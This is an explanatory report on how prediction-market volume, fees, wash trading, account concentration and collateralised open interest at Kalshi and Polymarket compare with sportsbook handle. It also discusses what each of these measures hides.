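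The estimate of a quarter may still be too high for September, because combos seem to have become cheaper. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) puts total combo wagers at about $7.1 billion between September 2025 and early November 2026. Subtracting El Safy's $1.42 billion leaves about $5.7 billion for the five months from June to October. Combos had $68 billion of notional volume from July to September. If customers had staked the whole $5.7 billion in those three months, that would be $12 of notional volume per dollar wagered. They also staked a good deal in June and October, so the ratio would be higher. If it was 20 to 1 on the September weekend, combos accounted for about 15% of the cash.

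The amount staked on combos nevertheless rose from $50 million in December 2025, the busiest month of that football season, to $463 million in May 2026. Stakes over the next five months came to $5.7 billion, four times the total for roughly the first eight months.

### The comparison with sportsbook handle

Sportsbooks report handle, the total that customers stake, and headlines often compare it with notional volume. After the Super Bowl in February 2026, one headline reported that prediction markets had overtaken sportsbooks, with $1.6 billion of volume against $1.4 billion of handle. H2's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a commentary by a gambling research firm, accepts both numbers but calls the comparison "nonsensical" because the two measures use different units. El Safy's ratio for contracts other than combos is $2.30 of notional volume per dollar of cash. At that ratio, $1.6 billion of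 volume would be about $700 million of cash, half the sportsbooks' handle. Including combos would lower the figure further.

Even a notional figure for the Super Bowl depends on which trades it includes. Kalshi's website showed $358 million for the market on the winner, but this included trading on all 32 teams since the start of the season, according to Legal Sports Report's *Kalshi March Madness Volume Blows Past Election Record*. Trading on the two finalists after they qualified came to $214 million.

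A better comparison starts from the takers' cash. Most recreational customers accept offers that market makers have posted, so the takers' side is closer to what a sportsbook would call a bet. O'Boyle compared the companies for the first quarter of 2026:

| First quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, cash paid by all takers | $13.30bn |
| Kalshi, cash paid by takers who bought YES | $8.93bn |
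| FanDuel, handle | $13.36bn |
| DraftKings, handle | $14.08bn |

The figure for all takers is too high in one respect, because it counts exits from a position as new bets. Suppose Ann buys 100 YES contracts at 30 cents as a taker, then accepts a market maker's bid and sells them at 55 cents. The data record her sale as the equivalent purchase of NO at 45 cents. Ann appears as a taker who spent $30 and then $45, although she bet only $30. A sportsbook customer who cashed out early would add only the original $30 to handle. Kalshi's trade data are anonymous, so nobody outside the company can identify and remove such exits.

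The taker figure also understates recreational betting by leaving out recreational customers who post their own offers and wait, and overstates it by including professionals who accept offers. Jason Robins, the chief executive of DraftKings, says that professional syndicates and institutions produce the vast majority of prediction-market volume in states with legal sportsbooks, as O'Boyle reports in *Robins* (2026). His company competes with prediction markets, so he has an interest in playing down the loss of ordinary customers to them. The Kalshi figures also cover more than sport, which accounted for about 80% of Kalshi's fees in that quarter.

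Counting only takers who bought YES excludes Ann's exit, because the data record it as a purchase of NO. It also excludes everyone who opened a position by buying NO, so O'Boyle treats the result as a likely lower bound. The bound is not strict, because a customer who leaves a NO position is counted as a buyer of YES.

Eilers & Krejcik Gaming, a gambling research firm, arrives at a lower figure using what it calls a "handle-analog", which it builds from trade-level data. According to HODL FM, the model tracks changes in open interest, trade prices and activity on the day an outcome is decided. Resale leaves open interest unchanged, so the model can discount resales that a simple sum of trades would include. The model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much weight each factor receives.

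Hello Rookie's *Kalshi Is Now the Fourth-Largest Sports Betting Operator in the US* estimates that US sports trading on all prediction markets came to roughly $2 billion of handle-comparable volume in March 2026, about 11% of the combined total with online sportsbooks. Kalshi alone had $13 billion of notional volume that month. The $2 billion estimate is also well below O'Boyle's YES-taker figure, which averages about $3 billion a month over the quarter but includes markets other than sport.

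Estimates of what customers wagered on Kalshi in a typical month of early 2026 therefore range from under $2 billion to about $4.4 billion. FanDuel and DraftKings each took about $4.5 billion to $4.7 billion a month. Kalshi was level with them only on the most generous measure, but even on the strictest it ranked fourth in the country in handle per adult, behind DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics. Many of its customers live where those companies cannot offer online betting. Edelstein (2026), in *EKG Report*, reports the firm's finding that 69% of sports trading on prediction markets came from the 19 states without online betting.

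Kalshi compared more favourably with sportsbooks during the football World Cup. In *Kalshi Volume Hits Another Record And Fees Top $10 Million Per Day* (2026), O'Boyle reports that takers who bought YES spent an average of more than $250 million a day over a week in late June. Over a full year, that pace would give Kalshi nearly twice DraftKings' handle, even on this conservative measure. A World Cup week is not typical, but this spending had already reached $136.2 million a day in early May. Over a full quarter, that would come to about $12 billion, slightly more than either DraftKings or FanDuel took in the second quarter of 2025.

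Handle is also flawed. *I'd Buy That For A Dollar*, from the newsletter Straight to the Point, points out that customers bet their winnings again and that sportsbooks hand out hundreds of millions of dollars in promotional money. If a customer deposits $50, wins an even-money bet and stakes the resulting $100 on another game, handle is $150 from a deposit of $50. If the sportsbook had given her the first $50 as a free bet, handle could be $150 without any deposit. The article favours reporting customer deposits and net revenue for both sportsbooks and prediction markets. Cash spent by takers on Kalshi also includes reused winnings, so comparing it with handle is reasonable.

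### Fee revenue as a cross-check

Comparing these businesses by fees avoids having to decide which trades count as bets. Kalshi earned $380 million in fees in the first quarter of 2026, of which $304.9 million came from sport, by InGame's calculation. DraftKings' revenue was $1.09 billion and FanDuel's was $1.14 billion.

Kalshi therefore earned about a third as much as either company. But it also charges less, so revenue alone doesn't show how much its customers wagered. Its fees came to about 1.2% of notional volume, or 2.9% of takers' cash, while DraftKings kept about 7.7% of its handle and FanDuel about 8.5%. At Kalshi's 2.9% rate, a handle the size of DraftKings' would have produced about $400 million. The fee figures are consistent with the three companies having taken similar amounts in bets, but they can't confirm it.

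The sportsbook percentages include everything the house wins, whereas an exchange's fees exclude what market makers earn. The difference is largest for combos, on which buyers lose about 15 cents per dollar wagered, according to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data*. El Safy estimates that fees take about 4.5 cents of that, and market makers collect most of the rest.

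Combos also make notional volume a less reliable guide to fees. Kalshi's fee per contract is highest near 50 cents and falls towards zero at very low or very high prices. El Safy estimated $63 million in fees on the first $14.0 billion of combos, or 0.45% of notional volume, which is well under half the rate for the whole exchange. But as a share of customers' cash, the combo fee is higher than the exchange average.

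Two record days illustrate the effect:

| | 11 July 2026 | 5 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notional volume | $2.11bn | $2.29bn |
| Combos' share of notional | about 38% | 59% |
| Takers' cash | over $600m | $540m |
| Fees | $17.2m | $14.5m |

Notional volume was 9% higher on 5 September, while takers spent at least 10% less and Kalshi's fees were 16% lower. Fees would have fallen further if Kalshi had not begun charging market makers on combos in August. Two weeks later, on a Saturday with $3.01 billion in notional volume, fees reached a record $18.2 million. Fees that day were 6% higher than on 11 July, while notional volume was 43% higher.

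Forecasts that convert volume into revenue at a constant rate can be wrong for the same reason. Bloomberg's *BofA Sees a $1.1 Trillion Market for Sports Event Betting in US* (2026) reports Bank of America's estimate that US sports contracts could reach $1.1 trillion in annual volume and, at a fee of about 1%, bring in around $10 billion. If all that volume were combos at El Safy's rate of 0.45%, revenue would be about $5 billion.

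Fees have still grown quickly. Kalshi's daily fee revenue rose from less than $50,000 at the start of 2025 to $13.5 million on 24 June 2026. O'Boyle's running total for the year was $850 million that week, so about $470 million had come in the second quarter to that point. DraftKings' sports revenue for the whole quarter was $891.9 million. For the third quarter, EconoTimes reports that the investment firm 1kx estimates fees across all prediction markets at more than $1.5 billion, 19 times the figure a year earlier.

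## How much volume comes from repeated trading, wash trading and a few large accounts?

Notional volume can greatly overstate how much money and how many people are behind it, even when a dashboard counts each trade once. Market makers use the same money many times a day, some traders trade with themselves to inflate volume (wash trading), and a small share of accounts does most of the trading. These categories can overlap, since a wash trader's accounts may also be among the busiest and largest.

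### Turnover

Turnover is the volume traded over a period divided by average open interest. High turnover means traders are passing the same contracts around, or getting their collateral back quickly and posting it again. In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Cara produced $300 of volume with an open interest of 100, so turnover was 3.

Ordinary market making raises turnover. Suppose the market maker from the earlier example, who bids 28 cents for YES and 70 cents for NO, has $98 on Polymarket and bids for 100 contracts on each side. If customers accept both bids, she can immediately redeem the 100 pairs for $100 and start again. Each round adds 200 contracts to notional volume, so ten rounds in a day produce $2,000 of volume from $98 of capital. These trades are genuine because a customer wanted to open or close a position in each one.

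Traders can open and close positions very quickly. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election, in which two of the largest traders closed more than half of their positions within the same second they opened them. They were profiting from price differences, which is legal. On Polymarket, positions that were opened and later closed by trading made up 66.8% of volume from November 2022 to October 2025. Sirolly and colleagues flag 24.2% of all volume as likely wash trading, so at least 42.6% of volume came from positions that were closed by trading and not flagged.

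Contracts that last only minutes free capital even faster. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026, pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that about 105,000 contracts traded in the median window. If all 288 windows in a day matched that median, daily notional volume would be about $30 million.

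Open interest in a window cannot exceed the number of contracts traded in it, provided that traders create pairs only by trading with each other. About $105,000 of collateral, released and deposited again every five minutes, could therefore support the whole $30 million a day, which means the collateral turns over at least 288 times a day. The same reasoning gives at least 96 times a day for Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, whereas someone who buys an election contract and holds it until the result uses her money once.

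Over 30 days, the five-minute contract would produce about $0.9 billion of notional volume, a tenth of Polymarket International's total for April 2026. Short contracts have an even larger effect on the number of trades. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) report in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* that cryptocurrency markets accounted for 67.2% of purchases on Polymarket up to March 2026 but only 25.2% of the money paid. Their figures imply an average purchase of about $15 in crypto, $92 in sport and $123 in politics.

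Some volume comes from trades made after the event has ended. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) relays this finding from Wired. The holder of a winning contract may sell it at 99 cents to get her money before settlement, and the buyer earns the last cent by waiting. If the result is already clear, such a trade adds $1 per contract to notional volume without improving the forecast.

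### Why wash trading was cheap

A wash trader trades with himself or with partners, so that volume rises but nobody takes on risk. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits this in the United States. Wash trades differ from the double-counted records described earlier, which were an accounting error.

Sirolly and colleagues describe a November 2024 case in a market on the Republican margin of victory in Pennsylvania. Two wallets, MAY175 and MAY176, passed 7,291 NO contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour at 98.3 cents each, while outsiders made only two trades. The pair added about 656,000 contracts to notional volume using roughly $14,500 of capital. Then an outsider's order arrived between theirs and took the other side of a trade. This is the main risk for wash traders, who cannot choose their counterparty and have to place both orders before anyone else reacts.

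Trading very cheap contracts back and forth takes even less money. Another wallet, monasa, sold 12,000 contracts to three partner wallets at 0.2 cents each and bought them back at 0.1 cents. It repeated this 280 times over several hours, each time with three new partners, and traded 6.7 million contracts in total. Each batch of 12,000 cost its buyers at most $24.

Polymarket charged no trading fees until 2026 and did not check its users' identities, so one person could open thousands of wallets and trade between them at almost no cost. Sirolly and colleagues traced payments among 1,028 wallets that traded almost entirely in sport. The money came from a single wallet, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The group traded 792 million contracts, worth $407 million, and lost $511. A 0.1% fee on that volume would have cost it $407,000. In the week of 28 October 2024, the group produced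 70% of the cash volume in Polymarket's sports markets.

The likely motive is an airdrop, a distribution of free cryptocurrency tokens to a platform's past users. Companies often give more tokens to users who have traded more, so people who expect an airdrop have a reason to inflate their volume. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers suggested customers did this on their own initiative, hoping to receive a Polymarket token. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, hinted at a token on 8 October 2025, and the company confirmed the airdrop later that month. Flagged trading also rose sharply in early October, which fits this motive but does not prove it. Wash traders could also have wanted to draw attention to a particular market, because Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their volume over the past 24 hours.

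### Finding groups that trade among themselves

A wallet that keeps opening and closing positions may belong to a market maker rather than a wash trader. Sirolly and colleagues therefore use a three-step method to look for wallets that do this mainly with other wallets that do the same.

The first step gives every wallet a starting score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when the wallet's holding falls by at least 99.5% from its peak. Using 99.5% instead of 100% catches traders who keep a few contracts to avoid detection.

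The second step adjusts each score for the company the wallet keeps. Let *sᵢ* be the starting score of wallet *i*, and let *bᵢⱼ* be the fraction of its volume that it trades with wallet *j*. The program repeatedly replaces each wallet's current score *xᵢ* using the rule

*xᵢ* ← ½ (*sᵢ* + Σ *bᵢⱼxⱼ*),

where the sum covers all of its counterparties. Half of the new score comes from the wallet's own behaviour and half from the scores of the wallets it trades with. The scores settled after 12 rounds. Some simple cases show how the rule separates wash traders from market makers:

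| Wallet | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Always closes, trades only with a partner that does the same | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, but does 10% of its trading with outsiders who score 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Market maker who always closes, and whose customers never do | 1 | 0.67 |
| Customer who never closes and trades only with that market maker | 0 | 0.33 |

In the third step, the program chooses a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market. At each possible cut-off, it measures what share of the suspected wallets' volume in that market involves wallets not under suspicion. It chooses the cut-off with the smallest share, because wash traders should trade mostly among themselves. It then flags trades in which both wallets reach the cut-off. If the share is above 10% at every cut-off, it flags nothing in that market.

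### What the method found

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to 67.7 million trades by 1.33 million wallets, from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. It flagged 24.2% of the 29.0 billion contracts traded. They found little sign of wash trading before mid-2024. The flagged share then climbed to nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October.

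| Category | Flagged share, whole period | Highest weekly share | Week beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% | 21 October 2024 |
| Elections | 17% | 95% | 24 March 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60% | 23 December 2024 |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% | 6 October 2025 |

These are shares of contracts, so they measure the distortion in notional volume. The distortion in cash volume may be smaller, because many wash traders choose contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. In the fifth-largest market in the data, on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, 326.5 million contracts traded for only $2.6 million in cash. The method flagged 98.5% of those contracts. In a separate test for groups of wallets that pass similar amounts around, Sirolly and colleagues flagged 4.7% of all contracts traded but only 0.4% of cash volume.

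No list of confirmed wash trades exists to test the method against, but some indirect evidence supports it. The method doesn't use the time or price of trades, yet wallets with high scores trade as wash traders would be expected to. Among wallets that closed any positions, 44% of those with scores of at least 0.9 typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those with scores below 0.8. Prices also moved less between the high-scoring wallets' opening and closing trades. Direct payments between wallets, which the method also doesn't use, are stronger evidence of common ownership. In the network of 1,028 wallets, the method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the group.

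It did less well with some other groups that the researchers identified by hand:

| Group | Wallets | Contracts traded | Profit or loss | Internal trading flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 109,142 | 932.7m | −$64,160 | 93.3% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109.2m | +$1,347 | 94.4% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 81.9m | +$1,469 | 8.7% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21.1m | −$2,419 | 0.0% |

The wallet monasa never sold its last 3,000 or so contracts during the 280 rounds, so the rule did not count its position as closed. The TwoTrade wallets traded in threes and sometimes held contracts until settlement, which kept many of their scores just below the cut-off.

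A more general way to avoid detection is never to sell. Two wallets with the same owner can buy opposite sides of a contract and wait for settlement, when one wins what the other loses. Neither closes a position by trading, so both start with a score of zero. Sirolly and colleagues considered this inefficient because it ties up capital, except in markets that settle soon. After their data ended, Polymarket launched a five-minute contract that could let a wash trader recover his money within minutes without selling, though he would have to pay the fees introduced in 2026. Because wash traders can avoid detection this way, the low figures for mid-2025 may mean that Polymarket suppressed wash trading or that the traders changed their methods.

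The method can also flag honest traders, such as two automated firms that trade frequently and mostly with each other. Using a wallet's record across all markets reduces this risk, because unconnected traders are unlikely to trade with each other in every market. Other cases are hard to classify. In one market, 3,866 wallets bought small amounts at 99.6 cents and sold them back at 99.5 cents to 12 apparently legitimate market makers. The wallets seem to have traded only to create activity, but the market makers need not have been involved. The method generally leaves such trades out.

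The total also depends on the cut-off. With a single cut-off for all markets, the flagged share is 18.0% at 0.99 and 29.2% at 0.9. Sirolly and colleagues chose some of their settings by checking which ones caught the obviously abnormal groups in a set of example markets. About a quarter is a reasonable estimate, but it is not precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

Estimates differ most for the 2024 US presidential election. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, estimated that about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market was likely wash trading (Fortune, 2024). It picked out high-volume traders, removed those who seemed to be market makers, and compared the remaining traders' purchases with their sales and their volume with their holdings. Sirolly and colleagues flagged nothing in the main Trump and Harris markets. But their method returns zero by design when no cut-off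 keeps the spillover below 10%, as happened in those markets. Suspicious wallets may have been mixed in with many genuine traders, so the result neither refutes nor supports the Chaos Labs estimate.

### Why other methods give lower figures

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) applies a simpler test to 600 Polymarket markets from 28 February to 27 March 2026. The test flags a trade if the same wallet is on both sides, or if the same two wallets trade again in the same market within about four minutes with maker and taker roles reversed. The flagged share was 0.97% in the median market, 4.5% at the 90th percentile and 22.2% in the highest market.

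Dubach describes these figures as a lower bound, because the test cannot detect three or more wallets passing contracts along a chain. It would detect MAY175 and MAY176 if they swapped the roles of maker and taker. But the bound isn't strict, because two busy market makers who sometimes accept each other's offers could meet the test without any arrangement between them.

Dubach's 0.97% is the figure for the median market, whereas the 24.2% is a share of total volume, so the difference between them is not evidence that wash trading fell. Sirolly and colleagues flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets, so the median market in their data had no flagged trades. Heavy wash trading in a few markets can make up a large share of total volume and leave the median close to zero.

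Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe filter out purchases by wallets that trade mostly with very few counterparties. For each wallet, they square the share of its volume traded with each counterparty and add up the squares. This index is 1 for a wallet that trades with only one other, 0.5 for one that splits its volume equally between two, and 0.01 for one that splits it equally among 100. They drop purchases by wallets with an index of 0.5 or more, which removes 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money paid between November 2022 and March 2026.

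The filter is a precaution for a study of returns, and neither percentage is an estimate of wash trading. Someone who has made only one trade, with one counterparty, has an index of 1, so the filter removes many legitimate newcomers. It also misses wash traders who spread their trades over many wallets, as monasa did with more than 1,800. The 3.9% is lower than the estimate by Sirolly and colleagues partly because it measures money, which gives little weight to the low-priced contracts that wash traders favour.

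*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies the network method to Polymarket's markets on whether geopolitical events would happen by given dates. Using data up to September 2026, it flags 13.8% of the contracts traded. The scores use only trades in those markets, so two unconnected specialists who repeatedly traded with each other there would look more suspicious than if the scores included their trades elsewhere. The figure also covers several years of trading in one kind of market, so it is not an estimate for the whole of Polymarket in 2026.

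### What fees changed in 2026

Polymarket introduced taker fees in stages, on crypto markets in January 2026, on some sports in February and on most other categories in March. A wash trader who controls both wallets pays the fee on every trade, so the same volume now costs him more.

Qin and Yang used the staggered dates on which fees began to compare markets that already had fees with markets that did not. They measured wash trading as the share of volume in closed loops, in which a series of up to five trades leads back to the wallet where it began. After fees began, that share fell by 0.036 percentage points. They interpret this as a sign that fees discourage wash trading. The fall is in the expected direction, but it is tiny, and the median share was already zero in every category. They also warn that nobody has checked the measure against confirmed cases of wash trading.

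Looking for loops is also a poor way to find this kind of trading. Sirolly and colleagues tested an older method that looks for closed cycles, and it caught only 26.5% of the volume that their own method flagged. The effect of the fees could therefore be much larger than Qin and Yang's figure, but we can't tell how large from Qin and Yang's data. Polymarket also introduced rebates for makers in February 2026, so a wash trader whose maker wallet qualifies recovers part of the fee his taker wallet paid.

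### A few accounts do most of the trading

Polymarket's genuine volume is also concentrated in a small share of accounts. Qin and Yang ranked every address on the first-generation exchange by the cash it traded from 2022 to April 2026:

| Role | Addresses | Addresses in the top 1% | Their share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 1,235,881 | about 12,400 | 84.1% |
| Takers | 2,612,688 | about 26,100 | 69.7% |

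The average maker address in the top 1% traded about 520 times as much as the average address outside it, and for takers the ratio was about 230. The ratio is probably higher for makers because quoting prices all day requires software and capital, while anyone with a phone can accept an offer. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, which combines the two roles and includes data up to August 2026, reports that the top 1% of wallets account for 79.2% of volume. Trading is also concentrated in a few events, with 1% of them accounting for 64.0% of volume.

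The accounts that trade the most money are rarely the ones that trade in the most events. Only three wallets were in the top 100 on both measures. A typical user trades much less. In a sample of 11,989 Polymarket accounts that Pew Research Center followed for six weeks from 7 May 2026, the median user made 46 trades on 10 different days, and the average trade was worth $6.50.

Although concentration across the platform is high, a typical market has dozens of competing makers. Some smaller markets depend on a handful. Dubach applied the sum-of-squares index to the makers in each of his 600 markets and found a median of 0.031, equivalent to about 32 makers of equal size. The equivalent number was about eight at the 90th percentile of concentration and fewer than three in the most concentrated market.

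### Wallets are not people

These figures count wallets, and one person may use many. The Lander group had more than 109,000 wallets, and another group, whose members all had random ten-letter names, had more than 43,000. Sirolly and colleagues found that 14% of all wallets had more than half of their volume flagged.

Wallet counts can therefore rise without a matching increase in participation. By early January 2025, more than half of the wallets that had ever traded on Polymarket had made their first trade in the two months since the US election, but open interest had not risen to match. Many of the wallets created from mid-2024 onwards had patterned names, such as a first name and a few random characters, and had gained or lost less than $1 in total.

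Traders who use several wallets can bias the concentration figures in either direction. If a large trader splits her trades among ten wallets, trading looks less concentrated than it is. If a wash trader opens 100,000 nearly inactive wallets, the top 1% grows to include 1,000 more wallets, which belong to real traders, and its share of volume rises. Correcting for this would require knowing who owns each wallet.

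Kalshi checks its customers' identities, but its public trade data are anonymous. A thousand trades could come from a thousand people or from one, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of volume that comes from the top 1% or use the network method. On exchanges like this, researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the first digits of trade sizes follow the usual pattern.

Identity checks and fees make wash trading riskier and more expensive on Kalshi than it was on Polymarket. But Kalshi has rewarded trading volume since September 2025, though only on trades priced between 3 and 97 cents, which excludes the cheapest way to produce volume. In September 2026, after posts on X alleged wash trading in Kalshi's perpetual futures, Kalshi (2026) called the rumours false. It added that the posts did not concern its prediction markets, except for a criticism of how the whole industry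 counts volume. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute Kalshi's denial without account-level records.

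## What does full collateral show about the money at risk, and what does it hide?

Open interest is much harder to inflate than volume. When the wallets MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same contracts back and forth 90 times, notional volume rose with each pass, but open interest did not change. To raise a fully collateralised market's open interest by $1 million, a wash trader would have to leave $1 million in escrow.

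### What the escrow guarantees

Open interest, counted at $1 per contract, equals both the money in escrow and the sum due at settlement. One side of every open pair will receive $1, and the exchange already holds that dollar.

A trader in ordinary futures deposits initial margin, which is only a fraction of his exposure, and receives a margin call, a demand for more money, when the price moves against him. If he can't pay, his broker closes the position, and any loss beyond his deposit falls on the broker or the clearing house. Ben never faces a margin call on his 100 NO contracts because he deposited $70 at the start, which is the most he can lose. If the price of NO falls from 70 cents to 45, he is $25 worse off but owes nothing more.

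Kalshi Klear's 2025 *Rulebook* requires every trader to keep enough money with Kalshi's clearing house or a broker to cover their "Maximum Downside Exposure", and the clearing house refuses any position that falls short. It keeps no separate fund to cover defaults, because a fully collateralised trader cannot default. Brokers must also set a customer's money aside before submitting an order and keep it there until the order trades or lapses. Customers have therefore committed somewhat more money than open interest shows, because open interest leaves out orders still waiting in the book.

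The guarantee covers the risk that the loser cannot pay, but not the risk of losses to the escrow itself. Kalshi Klear may invest customers' money in US government debt maturing within two years, in loans secured on such debt and in money market funds that hold it. It also monitors how much it would lose if its main settlement bank failed. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that Polymarket's first-generation exchange held its escrow in USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The exchange's traders therefore also relied on the token keeping its value.

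### Why notional means something different in swaps

The word "notional" comes from older derivatives markets, where it usually describes a sum that nobody pays. Suppose two companies agree to exchange interest on $100 million for five years. One pays a fixed 4% a year, and the other pays a variable market rate. In a year when the market rate averages 4.5%, the second company pays the first the difference, $500,000. The companies use the $100 million only to calculate the payments.

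The Bank for International Settlements, which compiles global derivatives statistics, defines notional amounts outstanding as the gross nominal value of all contracts concluded but not yet settled. It warns that these amounts are generally not the amounts at risk, and it separately publishes gross market value, which is based on the cost of replacing the open contracts at current prices.

In *Introducing ENNs* (2018), CFTC economists Haynes, Roe and Tuckman proposed another measure, entity-netted notionals (ENNs). It first converts each swap into the amount of a five-year swap with the same sensitivity to interest rates, since a three-month swap carries much less risk than a ten-year swap on the same notional. It then nets the opposite positions that two firms hold with each other in the same currency, and adds up the remainder. This reduced about $179 trillion of interest-rate swaps to about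 $15 trillion.

Event contracts can fall under the same US reporting rules as these swaps. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* (2026), an exchange that lists binary options might have to report each trade twice, once as an option and once as a swap. But the notional amount of a binary contract is a real payment, since the exchange pays $1 on every pair still open at settlement.

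Counting each contract at $1 is therefore reasonable for measuring open contracts, but much less meaningful for measuring trading volume, because each transfer counts the same escrowed dollar again. In the extreme case of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, about $105,000 of collateral could support roughly $0.9 billion of notional volume in 30 days.

### How much of the escrow is still in doubt

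Even for open contracts, $1 per pair is the total that the two sides divide, and the amount each side can still lose depends on the price. With YES at 99 cents, YES holders can lose 99 cents per contract and NO holders can lose only 1 cent.

If the price equals the true probability *p*, the average amount that will move from one side to the other is easy to calculate. With probability *p* the event happens, and NO holders lose contracts worth 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it doesn't happen, and YES holders lose contracts worth *p*. The expected transfer is

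*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| YES price | Escrow per pair | Expected transfer at settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| 90¢ | $1 | 18¢ |
| 99¢ | $1 | 2¢ |
| 8¢ | $1 | 15¢ |

An open interest of $100 million thus means about $50 million of expected gains and losses in an even contest, but only about $2 million once the price has reached 99 cents. Even when everyone regards a market as decided, its contracts count in full toward open interest until the exchange settles them.

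The two sides also contribute unequal shares of the escrow, which open interest doesn't show because it is only the total. In a typical Kalshi combo, with YES at 8 cents, customers put up $8 of every $100 of open interest and a market maker puts up the other $92.

### Holders, hedges and debts that open interest leaves out

An open interest of 100,000 contracts could belong to 10,000 people on each side or to one person on each side. Outsiders cannot tell which, because one person may own many Polymarket wallets and Kalshi's public trade data are anonymous.

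Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. The earlier proposal, described in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*, had a default reporting level of 25 contracts, a position that can pay at most $25. The identity data could show the CFTC how many people hold an exchange's open interest, but the public would learn this only if the CFTC or the exchanges published totals.

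A trader can make a large position almost riskless by taking the opposite side on a second exchange. Suppose Cara buys 100 YES contracts on the bill for 30 cents each on one exchange, and 100 NO contracts for 65 cents each on another. She pays $95 and will receive $100 whether or not the bill passes. If both trades create new pairs, the two exchanges together report 200 more contracts of open interest, although Cara has no exposure to the bill. Her remaining risk is that the exchanges word their contracts differently or rule differently on the same event, in which case she could receive $200 or nothing.

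Open interest figures also don't distinguish hedges of ordinary business risks from bets. A company that would lose $100 if the bill passed could buy Ann's 100 YES contracts for $30. It would then be $30 worse off whether or not the bill passed, so the contracts would have removed its uncertainty.

The guarantee against further losses also covers only what a trader owes the exchange. If Ben borrowed his $70 on a credit card and the bill passes, he owes the exchange nothing but still owes the card company $70 and interest. Open interest includes his $70 because it is in escrow, but doesn't show that he borrowed it.

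### Two NO contracts on rival candidates

Offsetting positions on the same exchange can be just as misleading. Suppose an election has several candidates, with YES at 30 cents for candidate A and 20 cents for candidate B. Dana thinks neither will win, so she buys NO on A for 70 cents and NO on B for 80 cents, paying $1.50 in total.

| Winner | NO on A pays | NO on B pays | Dana's profit or loss |
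|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | −50¢ |
| B | $1 | $0 | −50¢ |
| Anyone else | $1 | $1 | +50¢ |

A and B cannot both win, so at least one of her contracts must pay. She is certain to get $1 back and can lose only 50 cents.

If each market keeps its own escrow, the two hold $2 in total, with $1.50 from Dana and 50 cents from the people who bought YES on A and on B. Open interest is two contracts, or $2. The exchange will pay out $2 whoever wins, but one of those dollars is certain to go back to Dana. The traders are competing only for the other dollar, half of which came from Dana and half from the YES buyers.

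The excess grows with the number of candidates. If Dana buys NO on *m* rivals whose YES prices add up to *S*, she pays *m* − *S* dollars. At most one of the contracts can lose, so she gets back at least *m* − 1 dollars and risks 1 − *S*. With ten candidates whose prices add up to 95 cents, she would deposit $9.05 to risk 5 cents. She also gives up whatever she could have earned elsewhere on the extra money before settlement.

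### How exchanges release the trapped money

Kalshi returns the guaranteed dollar early to customers who opt in. Kalshi's *Collateral Return* gives the example of a trader who buys NO on two candidates for Secretary of State, at 60 and 70 cents. The positions cost $1.30 and at least one must pay $1, so Kalshi takes only 30 cents from her account. At settlement she receives $1 if neither candidate is confirmed, and nothing if one of them is.

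The same feature works for contracts on different thresholds of one number. A trader might buy YES on more than 1 million airport security check-ins in a day for 80 cents, and NO on more than 3 million for 70 cents. At least one of the two contracts pays $1 whatever the total is, so only 50 cents of the $1.50 is at risk.

Collateral return is off for new Kalshi users unless they switch it on, and those who do may be unable to sell positions on which they have already received money back. Kalshi fixes the setting for each event when the customer places her first order on it, even if that order never trades. Two customers with identical positions can therefore have different amounts on deposit.

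Collateral return satisfies the clearing house's rule, which is based on the trader's maximum loss rather than $1 for every pair, but it breaks the simple link between open interest and escrow. If Dana used it, the clearing house would hold 50 cents from her and 50 cents from the YES buyers. That $1 is enough because at most $1 remains to be paid out. It would go to the holder of YES on A if A wins, the holder of YES on B if B wins, and Dana otherwise. But two pairs would remain open. The help page does not specify how Kalshi counts them, but if it counts both, open interest is $2 against $1 of collateral.

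Polymarket's method changes the contracts traders hold. Its negative-risk markets link outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Dana can exchange her NO on A and her NO on B for $1 in cash plus one YES on every other candidate. She still wins if anyone except A or B is elected, and still has 50 cents at risk. The owners of the YES contracts on A and B keep them. Together, Dana and these owners now hold one YES on each candidate. Exactly one of those contracts will pay, so $1 of escrow covers them all.

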